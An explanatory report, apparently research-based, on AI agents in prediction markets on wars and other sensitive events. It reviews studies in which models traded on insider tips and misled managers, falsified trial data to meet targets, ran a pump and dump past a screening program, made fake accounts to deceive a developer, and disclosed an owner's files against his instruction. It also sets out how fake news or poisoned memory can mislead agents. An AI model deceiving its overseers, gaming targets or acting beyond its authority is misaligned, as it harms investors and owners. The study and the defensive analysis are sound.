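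Nobody knows what share of trading on prediction markets comes from AI agents, but studies have found that trading is concentrated in a small share of accounts. In Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 vote, users with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of all users but accounted for 78.7% of the dollars traded, according to Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). These users made 1.5 cents per dollar traded after fees, while people who traded only once lost 56 cents. Polymarket looks similar: the top 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of the money, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

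The 78.7% is a poor estimate of AI trading. To pass 5,000 trades in that month, a user had to average more than 150 a day, and Crane and Strumpf write that such users must be watching the market continuously or trading by algorithm. But a market maker's fixed-rule program can easily trade that much, and so can a team of professionals working in shifts. The data are also from 2024, when agents able to trade on their own were much less capable and probably rare.

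Investigators who look only for very active accounts could also miss AI agents. The busiest agent in Prediction Arena made 886 trades in 57 days, and Grok 4.1 Fast made about two a day. None of the six agents traded nearly enough to fall in Crane and Strumpf's most active group. An agent that researches each bet may trade no more often than a keen amateur.

### From weather to war

Public tests provide little evidence of how well AI agents trade in markets on sensitive events. Claude Opus 4.5 settled more political positions on Kalshi than any other model tested, but it won 8 of only 15, a sample far too small to show skill. Dominus cites a *Financial Times* test in which AI predicted Federal Reserve rate decisions as well as the market did. That is limited evidence of skill, because Polymarket's prices favored the right outcome a day ahead in all 51 central bank decisions that Fan and colleagues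 examined. An agent also can't expect to profit from trading if its forecasts only match the market's prices.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies the main open question as how far AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions carries over to other kinds. Secret operations are probably among the hardest cases, because an agent can read every public report about troop movements and still have no way to learn the date of a raid. Prices for unscheduled geopolitical events contained almost no information about timing, so an agent with the same public evidence would struggle to improve on them. Once news breaks, speed matters most, and an agent that checks the market every 15 minutes would trade after faster traders had moved the price.

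Agents may do better where the useful evidence is public but tedious to collect. They could read the settlement rules of thousands of contracts, as a few traders did with the Netflix earnings call, or look for inconsistent prices among contracts that cover the same event with different deadlines. This is an inference from what language models do well, and none of these tests measured it.

Insiders can make an agent lose money even when its forecasts are accurate. Suppose an agent studies ten contracts on possible strikes. It gives each strike a 10% chance, and one of the ten happens. Yes costs 15 cents in every market, so the agent offers to buy up to 10,000 No shares of each contract at 85 cents. In each of the nine markets where no strike happens, other traders sell it 5,000 shares and it makes $750, for a total of $6,750. In the tenth, people who know about the strike sell it all 10,000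 shares, and it loses $8,500. The agent loses $1,750 overall despite accurate forecasts and favorable prices, because it bought the most shares in the one market where the sellers knew the outcome.

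## Could an AI agent manipulate a market or trade on secrets?

An AI agent that forecasts badly can still do harm by lying, or by trading on false information or secrets. In simulated markets, language models have traded on a confidential tip, promoted an asset they planned to sell, and changed their trades after reading fake news. None of these experiments used a prediction market on a sensitive event, so we can only infer how agents would behave in one.

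Suppose the owner of a freight company gives an AI agent $2,000 and access to the web and the company's email, and tells it to make as much money as possible. A contract pays $1 if one fictional country, Norland, strikes another, Sudland, by June 30. The agent buys 10,000 Yes shares at $0.20. A week later the price is $0.12, and the agent is down $800.

### When the only instruction is to make money

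The agent could sell, wait, or post a false report that Norland is massing troops. The owner had not asked it to lie or told it not to. If the report raised the price to $0.30 and the agent sold all its shares at that price, the $800 loss would become a $1,000 profit.

The best-known test of whether an AI agent will trade on inside information dates from 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a firm in financial trouble. A colleague sent it a tip about a surprise merger and warned that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that they had traded on inside information. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, reports that GPT-4 made the illegal trade in most runs and seldom told its manager the true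 reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced such trades to nearly zero but did not eliminate them.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models differ widely. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) repeated the test on seven of them, using the original text and 36 rewordings and running each version 300 times. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never made the illegal trade. Models from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba did, at rates that depended on details that should not matter. For example, Meta's Llama 3.3 made the trade in 88% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management, but in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners.

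The published wording may cause some of the failures. In a follow-up with 200 new rewordings, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the original text but in only 1% with much shorter versions. One possible explanation is that the model learned to imitate accounts of the 2023 test in its training data. The shorter versions may also put less pressure on the model.

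This makes a later repeat of the test harder to interpret. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, used the same scenario with seven downloadable models, five of them Llama models or built on Llama. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three did so in 68.2%. When the prompt put the firm's survival at stake, the rates rose to 41.5% and 95.6%. Single agents and teams both misled the manager after about 91% of illegal trades, so teams deceived the manager more often mainly because they made more illegal trades. One team member's job was to pass on public and private market signals, which may have made the tip look like a normal part of the work.

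The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are a better guide to the cheap agents a small trader might run at home than to the leading models of late 2026.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on 40 simulated jobs in which honest work might miss a performance target. In one job, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 so that they would qualify. The table shows how often four families of models deliberately broke a rule, as judged by a panel of AI models.

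| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.3% (4.5) | 0.0% (4.7) |
| GPT | 6.3% (5.1) | 21.2% (5.5) |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% (3.0) | 43.8% (3.1) |
| Grok | 40.0% (4.1) | 62.8% (4.20) |

Only the increases for GPT and Grok are statistically significant, but they show that newer models are not always safer. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a test version of Grok 4.20 were also among the six models that traded real money in Prediction Arena.

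Each job came in two versions. One ordered the agent to meet the target, and the other only mentioned that the target mattered. GPT-5.5 broke rules in 17.5% of runs with the order and 25% without it, so the freight company's agent might consider cheating even if the owner didn't demand a profit. When Grok 4.20 later judged its own work, it rated 46 of its 49 bad runs as unethical, so ignorance doesn't explain much of this behavior either. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, which tested whether 2024 models would misuse customers' money, speculates that most models treat breaking the law as one more downside to weigh against the gains.

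Only four of the 40 jobs involved finance, and the researchers designed all of them to tempt the agent. The percentages are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often a trading agent would cheat in practice.

An agent might also arrive at manipulation gradually, by repeating what worked before. In *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025), David Byrd trained a trading program by trial and error and let it control a language model that posted on a simulated social network. Another program in the market traded on the mood of the posts. The first program learned to manipulate the second, and this raised the first program's profit by about 50%, according to Ren and colleagues. The freight company's agent could follow a similar path if it kept notes on its trades. If a true post about troop movements raised the price a little and a slightly exaggerated one raised it more, the agent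 might be inventing reports after a month.

### When a person wants the manipulation

If the owner tells the agent to spread the false report, some models would refuse, but a model that refuses in one run may help in the next. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model wrote to an investor without mentioning the payment and removed the record of it from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it refused at the outset to send investors a misleading figure.

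In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents could carry out a whole scheme. They put ten agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. The agents' instructions assigned roles in a pump and dump, in which people talk up an asset to sell it at a higher price.

In one run, an agent with $500,000 created a token called MOON and privately asked a second agent to promote it. The promoter told everyone that the price could rise three- to fivefold while secretly planning to sell. A third agent, playing a small trader, spent about $4,000 on MOON and cited the promoter's advice. A screening program blocked the creator's attempts to sell four rounds in a row, but in the next round the creator's 35 million tokens were gone and its cash was up by about $17,000. The program checked financial requests one at a time and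 did not screen messages, so the promotion could continue even while the program was blocking sales.

The agents' instructions described the scheme, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent one like it. It also doesn't show that anyone lost money. After one round, the small trader sold half its tokens for about what it had paid for all of them.

People ran pump and dumps long before AI. Agents mainly save labor, because they can search thousands of contracts for ones with few traders, keep many accounts active and write supporting stories. They don't reduce the money at risk. A trader who splits $2,000 among 20 accounts can still buy only 10,000 shares at $0.20. If nobody believes the story about Norland's troops, the freight company is left with shares that may pay nothing.

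Cheaper labor matters most in small markets. If an attempt to manipulate a contract has a 30% chance of making $1,000 and otherwise loses $200, it gains $160 on average. That would not cover $900 of human labor, but it would easily cover $20 in computing costs. Agents could also make it cheaper to correct prices. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, the reward for undoing a 5-point push on Manifold was about ten cents, too little for a person but perhaps enough for a very cheap agent. It is unknown whether cheaper labor would help manipulation or correction more. In a market on a secret operation, the manipulator probably has the advantage, because inventing a story takes less evidence than disproving one.

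### How persuasive are the stories?

Chatbots can shift people's political opinions in conversation. A single false post about troops might have less effect, because people who see it haven't agreed to a discussion and may ignore it. Traders also have more reason to check a claim than people chatting about politics, because they lose money when they believe something false. But in a thin market, a manipulator can move the price by fooling a few buyers, who need to believe the story only until the manipulator has sold.

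A manipulator also needs a model that will comply. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for extreme positions such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Models that refuse extreme requests might still write a rumor about troops, because it looks far more ordinary than a call to extremism.

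Agents have already used false identities to deceive a real person, though not in a market. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found this during a test of hacking skills. A Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code, created fake accounts to urge a developer to add it to a project, and then claimed it was an innocent mistake. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes the actions as unauthorized steps toward completing a cybersecurity challenge. An agent with a profit target might use similar tactics to promote a false story, but that is an inference from a different kind of task.

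### When someone deceives the agent

Someone can also manipulate a price by deceiving an honest agent. Suppose the freight company's agent has not bought anything yet, and a stranger owns 8,000 Yes shares that cost $0.20 each. The stranger plants a false report about Norland's troops where the agent will read it. The agent raises its estimate of the chance of a strike and buys the stranger's 8,000 shares at $0.25 each, spending its $2,000. The stranger makes $400. When the report proves false and the price returns to $0.20, the agent's shares are worth $1,600.

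In ordinary price manipulation, the manipulator has to buy at rising prices and hope that others follow. Here the agent's own money pushes up the price, so the stranger risks only the money spent on the original shares. The stranger also doesn't need to hack the agent, because reading the news is part of its task.

Several simulations described by Ren and colleagues suggest that such deception can work. A system called AutoRedTrader wrote fake financial news and refined it based on how a trading agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items influenced the agent's decision process, and 26.7% changed the trade. In another study, altering the headlines on one day cut an agent's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.7. Language models also tend to copy an analyst's rating in a report, even if the rating is fake.

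An AI agent can be deceived without being given false facts. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They changed how one firm's agent received its market information, but not the market or the agent's instructions. Prices shifted, sometimes sharply. Competitors that received normal information were also affected, because they responded to the first firm's prices. Larger models were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

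These experiments used stocks and consumer prices, where an agent can compare a suspicious report with company accounts or past sales. An agent would have much less evidence for checking a report about a secret operation. Norland's government might say nothing or deny the report whether or not the operation was real, so neither response would prove much. Agents may therefore be easier to fool about sensitive events than the simulations suggest, though no experiment cited here tested this.

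People have already tried to plant false evidence around war markets. The fake email attributed to the reporter Emanuel Fabian was presumably meant for people, but an agent searching for the latest news might have found it too. To avoid being misled, the agent would have needed to notice that the email contradicted Fabian's published article.

The damage can outlast the false report if the agent saves what it has read. In one simulation that Ren and colleagues describe, false entries in an agent's memory persisted from one session to the next. The freight company's agent might delete the link to the fake report but keep a note that Norland is preparing to attack. It could then keep buying Yes shares for weeks, and its owner would find no obvious reason for the purchases in each day's news.

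### When the agent has access to a secret

Suppose the freight company carries supplies for Norland's army under a contract that requires secrecy. On June 10 the army emails the company to ask it to move a delivery from July to June 18. The agent reads the email, decides that a strike is more likely than it had thought, and buys more Yes shares.

The 2023 test and its repeats gave an agent a confidential fact and an opportunity to use it, so they are direct evidence for this kind of trade, at least in simulation. But the problem was unusually obvious in these tests, because the colleague's message described the tip as inside information and mentioned that management would object. The army's email would be one of hundreds about deliveries and might not carry any warning. A model that always refuses to use a tip marked as secret could still use an unmarked one without recognizing that it was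 breaking a duty.

The owner might not notice either. Ren and colleagues cite research on financial tasks in which the inputs that models said mattered did not match those that had driven their answers. The agent could cite a newspaper article as the reason for its purchase, and nobody could tell from that explanation whether the email had influenced the decision. Keeping the agent away from the company's email would be more reliable than asking it to ignore what it reads there.

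Many organizations face a version of this problem. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a law review article, examines AI risks at brokers and investment advisers, and notes that publicly traded companies also face a substantial risk of insider trading. Someone could also use a secret about one company to bet on another, which lawyers call shadow trading. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) examines whether language models can find the companies to which such a secret applies. Prediction markets offer many more targets. The army's email could inform bets on a strike, a ceasefire or a minister's resignation, and an agent could search all of those contracts in minutes.

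An agent can also reveal a secret without trading on it. In another run of the fictional founder's case, GPT-5.5 found the payment, sent facts from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Many people would sympathize, but an agent willing to disclose its owner's files for a good reason might also disclose a military schedule because it believed a warning would save lives.

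### When the agent works out the secret

Even without the email or any other confidential file, the agent could read public information about flights, shipping and official travel every day. If it concludes from this that Norland will attack on June 24, it has done what a good human analyst does. Betting on that conclusion may be lawful, but the bet could still reveal the operation.

Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 2%, and the agent finds five clues, each twice as common before an attack as on an ordinary night. If the clues are independent, each one doubles the odds, which rise from 2:98 to 64:98, a chance of about 40%. But if all five clues come from the same training exercise, they should count only once, and the chance is about 4%. An agent that treated them as independent would pay up to 40 cents for a share worth about 4 cents.

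Language models may well make such mistakes. Ren and colleagues describe a test on prediction market questions in which every model was overconfident, and more reasoning made the problem worse. Planners can also plant false clues, as the US military did by sending decoy bombers in another direction before it struck Iran in June 2025. Polymarket's prices contained almost no information about the dates of unscheduled events, which suggests that traders using public evidence seldom work them out. The claim that agents could work out these dates is therefore an inference, with some evidence against it.

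Agents could still change the risk because thousands of them might check every public trace of every possible operation each night for small profits, which few analysts would do. Most would be wrong most of the time. If one was right, its bet could alert Sudland just as an insider's would, and Norland's planners would lose the element of surprise even though nobody had leaked anything.

A correct inference would also be hard to distinguish from a leak. An agent that worked out the date could make the same trades as an officer who knew it, from an equally new account. As agents get better at this, screens for well-timed bets will flag more innocent traders. Real insiders would also gain an excuse. In a discussion of securities cases, Business Law Today's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* suggests that a defendant who traded with AI help may be able to create reasonable doubt about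 whether the secret prompted the trade. To rebut that defense, prosecutors would want a record of what the agent had read before it placed the order.

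## What happens when many of the traders are AI agents?

One agent that spots a wrong price may not have enough money to correct it, but thousands of agents might correct it within minutes. In simulations, language models push prices toward an asset's true value when they can see roughly what that value is, but away from it when they all read the same false commentary. Some simpler trading programs also learn to avoid competing with one another, though language models have shown little sign of enforcing such an arrangement. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated markets, quizzes and forecasting tests, so applying it to markets on sensitive events is an inference.

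### How agents could correct a false price

Suppose a strike has a 20% chance of happening, and a manipulator has pushed the price of Yes to $0.30. A No share then costs $0.70 but is worth $0.80 on average. If 500 agents notice this and spend $70 each, they can buy 50,000 No shares. To hold the price at $0.30, the manipulator has to buy the matching Yes shares for $15,000, and can expect to lose $5,000.

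Like human traders, the agents need enough money and some evidence from outside the market for this to work. Their mistakes also have to be largely independent, so that agents who overestimate the chance of a strike offset those who underestimate it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether AI traders make prices more accurate in a simulated market for one asset. Its true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were language models that saw a rough estimate of the true value. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. This result may not carry over to a prediction market on a secret raid, where nobody gives traders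 an estimate of the true probability.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested three agents trading a contract on whether a company's profits would pass a target. Each agent had only part of the relevant information about the company's sales. In the two easier versions, the typical final price of the correct outcome was almost $1. In the hardest version, each agent knew two of three facts, and the contract paid only if exactly two of the three were true. The typical price there was $0.50, no better than a coin toss. Newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did better in the easier versions but not in the hardest.

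Galanis also started the markets at 30, 50 or 70 cents, which is similar to a manipulator pushing the price before anyone else trades. The starting price made no detectable difference on average, but it mattered in the hardest version. Agents seem able to correct a false price when they can work out the answer, but much less so when they have to infer it from one another's trades.

An agent also needs a way to tell when its own forecast is better than the price. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a Claude model sometimes disagreed with a market by more than 20 percentage points. The model beat the market in 80.9% of these disagreements when the price was close to 50%, but in only 19.8% when the market was nearly certain. A sensible agent would therefore usually not trade against a price of 5 cents, even if a manipulator had pushed it there.

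### Ten agents worth 1.4 forecasters

It is easier to test whether agents make independent mistakes than how they would behave in a prediction market on a war. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on quiz questions that each had one right and one wrong answer. Each agent started with $100 and traded with an automated market maker. The market maker used the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Robin Hanson devised so that people could always trade, even in a market with few traders.

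The rule keeps count of how many Yes shares (*y*) and No shares (*n*) traders hold. It sets the price of Yes at

e^(*y*/*b*) ÷ (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)),

where *b* controls liquidity. The cost of a trade is the change it causes in *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)). With *b* = 100, as in this experiment, someone who buys 20.1 Yes shares in a new market pays $10.54 and raises the price from 50 to 55 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 55% expects to make the most money by stopping there, so the rule rewards people for moving the price to what they believe. Whoever runs the market can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69.

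The ten agents tended to get the same questions wrong, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70. If *N* forecasters have errors of the same size, and every pair has the correlation ρ, their average forecast is about as reliable as that of

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For ten agents with a correlation of 0.70, this is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

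| Correlation of errors | Ten agents are worth | A thousand agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula describes a simple average, and a market gives more weight to agents with more money. Still, the markets behaved much as the formula predicts. They favored the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, whether they had 5 agents or 40. A single agent was right 70.2% of the time.

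Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to direct preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two answers. In Tulu 3, an open model, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it in the small version, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. A plausible explanation is that the training makes a model settle on one answer, so its copies give that answer more often.

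Mixing different models reduced the correlation between agents' errors the most. Across four families of small models, the correlation was about 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

These results warrant caution because the models were small and the quiz, TruthfulQA, consists of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. Models that learned from the same human writing should share more mistakes on these questions than on a question such as the date of a ceasefire. The agents also had no news to search. The comparison of training stages is the strongest part of the study because the questions were the same at each stage.

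### Opponents who skip bets

Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. With eight of these opponents among the ten agents, the market favored the right answer 55.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 77.2% when the opponents did not bet if the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. Begin and colleagues suggest that a strong consensus deters opponents because it is expensive to overturn. Pushing a price from 90 cents to 10 cents would cost about $220 under their pricing rule, more than twice an agent's starting money.

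This is weak evidence that real manipulators would give up. The researchers' program, rather than the opponents themselves, canceled the skipped bets, and it did so by checking the price of the right answer, which a real manipulator might not know. The opponents also ran the same model as the honest agents and presumably shared many of its mistakes, so when the model was wrong, an opponent betting against its own belief was betting on the right answer. This may be why the market with eight opponents did better than one with ten honest agents, which was right about 68% of the time, although the margins of error overlap. A manipulator who wants a headline may also be willing to pay the $220.

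### Do leading models share mistakes?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 real forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from different companies. Some of that correlation comes from chance in the outcomes themselves. If two forecasters correctly give a strike a 20% chance and it happens, both miss by 80 points, although neither made a mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault. If newer agents had the same bias, a market full of them would overprice bets that a strike will happen.

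Stock picks made in real time have the same problem of interpretation. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, and calculated that the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. But Zhang left out "hold" recommendations, which hides some disagreement, and identical calls on the same stock are bound to be right or wrong together.

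Ross and colleagues avoided the problem of luck by comparing models' trades rather than their accuracy. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value. The remainder was so similar across models that averaging it over any number of such models would eliminate only about half of its variance. More capable models resembled one another more, and it made no clear difference whether they came from the same company. The sample is small, since the same seven models make up all 21 pairs, but the results suggest that buying agents from several companies may not provide much independence.

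A model whose forecasts differ from the others' is valuable even if it isn't the most accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 real questions. Grok 4 was third in individual accuracy, but leaving it out hurt the team most, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

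Ren and colleagues cite experiments at the Federal Reserve in which language models herded less than people did, relying mostly on their own information. But even agents that never look at one another's trades can all buy on the same morning if they interpret the same news in the same way.

### One false report, many buyers

The danger of shared mistakes is clearest when someone deliberately spreads false information. In a second version of their simulation, Ross and colleagues showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with only random traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction after ordinary mixed commentary, but only 42% to 68% did after the false commentary. Claude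 Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, had the lowest share.

The test was harsh, because the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value and no source contradicted them. But a market on a secret operation could come close to these conditions, since a false report about troops may be the only fresh evidence available. Unlike a human crowd, a popular model can be copied exactly, so a manipulator could also try out false reports on a private copy until one worked, then publish it for thousands of agents to read.

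Agents with different sources of evidence would be harder to fool all at once. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), giving each agent its own share of the evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence.

### Making more money by competing less

Agents could also distort prices without anyone lying to them. Suppose two agents learn from satellite pictures that a contract trading at 20 cents is worth 50. The price rises by one cent for every 1,000 shares they buy, and for simplicity both pay the final price. If each buys the amount that is best for itself given the other's order, they buy 10,000 shares each, the price reaches 40 cents, and each can expect to make $1,000. If each buys only 7,500 shares, each can expect to make $1,125, but the price stops at 35 cents, further from the contract's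 value, so the public gets a worse forecast.

Each agent would have an incentive to cheat, because it could expect to make about $1,266 by buying 11,250 shares while the other buys 7,500. The agents will therefore keep holding back only if cheating brings a penalty later, or if they never discover that it is profitable.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simulated traders can learn to hold back from aggressive trading without any agreement or communication. Each program kept a table of the profit it expected from each action in each situation, usually chose the best one, and sometimes tried another. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank, Goldstein gives two reasons why the programs hold back. In a calm market, a program can tell from the price that a rival has traded too aggressively,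 and it responds by trading aggressively itself. The second reason, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity," applies in a noisy market, where an aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck and the programs abandon such trades before learning that they are profitable on average.

Goldstein also describes programs with some ability to plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, they pushed the price up further and then sold to traders who buy whatever has been rising. Language models might be exploited this way, since *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that they tend to expect past price movements to continue.

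The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. His point about the word is fair, but the price misleads anyone who relies on it just as much whether the traders agreed to hold back or learned to.

### Do language models punish cheats?

The programs in those simulations were not language models. To test whether language models behave the same way, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made two identical copies of a running market and forced one agent in one copy to cheat for a single round. Any difference between the copies in how the agent's rival then behaved was a response to the cheating.

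None of the language models that traded an asset punished cheating unless the researchers had told them to. They also earned no more than they would have under ordinary competition, so there was no cartel to protect. In a separate game where agents set prices for competing firms, only one of the nine agents, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of its eight sessions. Several models wrote about price wars that they never started, so what they wrote was a poor guide to what they did.

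Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match each cut. When copies of the model played one another, they kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine runs. Copies trained against a different rival earned the same high profits, but none of them punished a cut. High profits alone therefore don't show that anyone is enforcing a cartel. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that language models in simulated auctions miss the competitive price even without colluding.

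The evidence for collusion among today's language models is weak, particularly in trading. It could become stronger if companies train agents to profit from trading against other agents, as Tran and Yu did with prices.

### Contracts that expire

Once a strike has happened and the winning shares have paid out $1 each, neither agent in the satellite example can use that market to punish the other for cheating. They would have to trade against each other again in later contracts. If the rival responded to cheating by going back to buying 10,000 shares in those contracts, the cheating agent would lose $125 on each, so its losses over two contracts would exceed the $141 it gained by cheating.

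Trading agents meet often in some markets and rarely in others. In Frick (2026), *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, two simulated firms could learn to keep prices high within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they punished price cuts enough to make them unprofitable. If each contract counted as one round, Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin market would provide 50,000 rounds in about six months, but a daily contract on a strike would take 137 years. Agents might learn faster by trading many times within each contract or by practicing in a simulation. Holding back also works only if few traders have the information, so it is more likely to work in a market on a secret operation than in one on an election.

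The fixed payout in a prediction market helps correct prices. A stock can stay overpriced for years, but a trader who buys No at 70 cents and is right receives $1 on a known date, whatever other agents believe. The payout still comes too late for a family that relied on a wrong price, and each war provides few outcomes from which agents could learn that they share a bias.

Trading rules matter too. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, warns that rules that cope well with random mistakes may fail when traders all make the same ones. The logarithmic rule always offers a price. In the order books of Kalshi and Polymarket, however, agents that share an opinion all want to buy the same side, and market makers may withdraw their offers at the same moment if they use similar models. Shared mistakes could therefore move the price of a thinly traded war contract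 further than the simulations suggest, though none of these studies tested this.

### Hardly any evidence from live markets

Few studies observe AI agents trading together in a live market, as Ren and colleagues note in their survey. The six agents in Prediction Arena traded real money in the same Kalshi markets, but six accounts of $10,000 each cannot show how a market full of agents would behave.

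Public records don't show whether a person or a program made a trade, and product labels are unreliable. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of investment agents on blockchains, found that most of the products sold as agents do not trade autonomously.

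## What can platforms and AI developers do?

Platforms often can't tell whether a person or an AI agent placed an order, so the most dependable safeguards work on any trader. The simplest is to refuse to list a contract, but traders can then look for the same bet at a venue with fewer checks. Platforms designed most of their current safeguards for human traders. The evidence on agents comes mainly from simulations and one small live test, so most claims about how well these safeguards would work on agents are inferences.

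### Refusing a contract

Kalshi says it does not list markets on war, assassination or violence. In June 2026 it also began scoring each proposed market on six factors. For example, a market scores as riskier if a single person decides the outcome or the event could be connected to military action. Kalshi may reject a high-risk market if its subject is unimportant, which resembles Macey and Enriques's advice to drop contracts whose forecasts have little value. Kalshi's announcement gives no weights or cutoffs, so outsiders can't check how the contract on Ali Khamenei would have scored.

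Refusing to list a contract works equally well against people and agents, because neither can trade it and the platform doesn't have to detect who is trading. Withdrawing a contract later is a poor substitute, since any leak may already have happened. If the platform refunds bets on withdrawn contracts, traders who expect to lose also have a reason to start a public outcry, and agents could write the complaints with little effort.

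For contracts that stay listed, venues can reduce disputes by writing clearer rules, and they can make last-minute attempts to move the price harder by settling on averaged prices. PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts* reports that Kalshi has built an AI agent to help with problems in contract wording.

### Identity and employment checks

Kalshi already checked customers' identities, and since June it has also asked them where they work before letting them trade in high-risk markets. A Google employee, for example, might be blocked from markets about Google. But according to Quartz (2026), Kalshi does not plan to cross-check the answers unless something prompts an inquiry, so an insider who lies can start trading, although the lie could later help prove intent.

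Kalshi says its screening tools blocked more than 100 potential insider trades in the first quarter of 2026, before the employment checks began. The company matches customers' names against campaign finance records to find paid campaign staff, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). It is unclear how many of the blocked traders knew anything useful. NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that at least one campaign staffer got around the block and shared trading records with NPR.

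An AI agent has no employer, so the form describes only its owner. The freight company's owner could truthfully answer "freight" while the agent was reading the army's delivery schedule. It would be better to ask the owner which files and mailboxes the agent can read. Owners could lie about that too, but the question might lead an honest owner to notice the problem and cut off the agent's access.

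Polymarket's US platform requires real identities, while its international platform lets people trade anonymously. According to Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective wants every trader to prove their identity and venues to withhold payouts on suspicious trades until they have investigated. Withholding payouts would make disposable wallets less useful, since the owner would have to come forward to collect. It would also delay payment to bettors who were just lucky, so a venue should treat suspicion as a reason to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing.

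### Position limits

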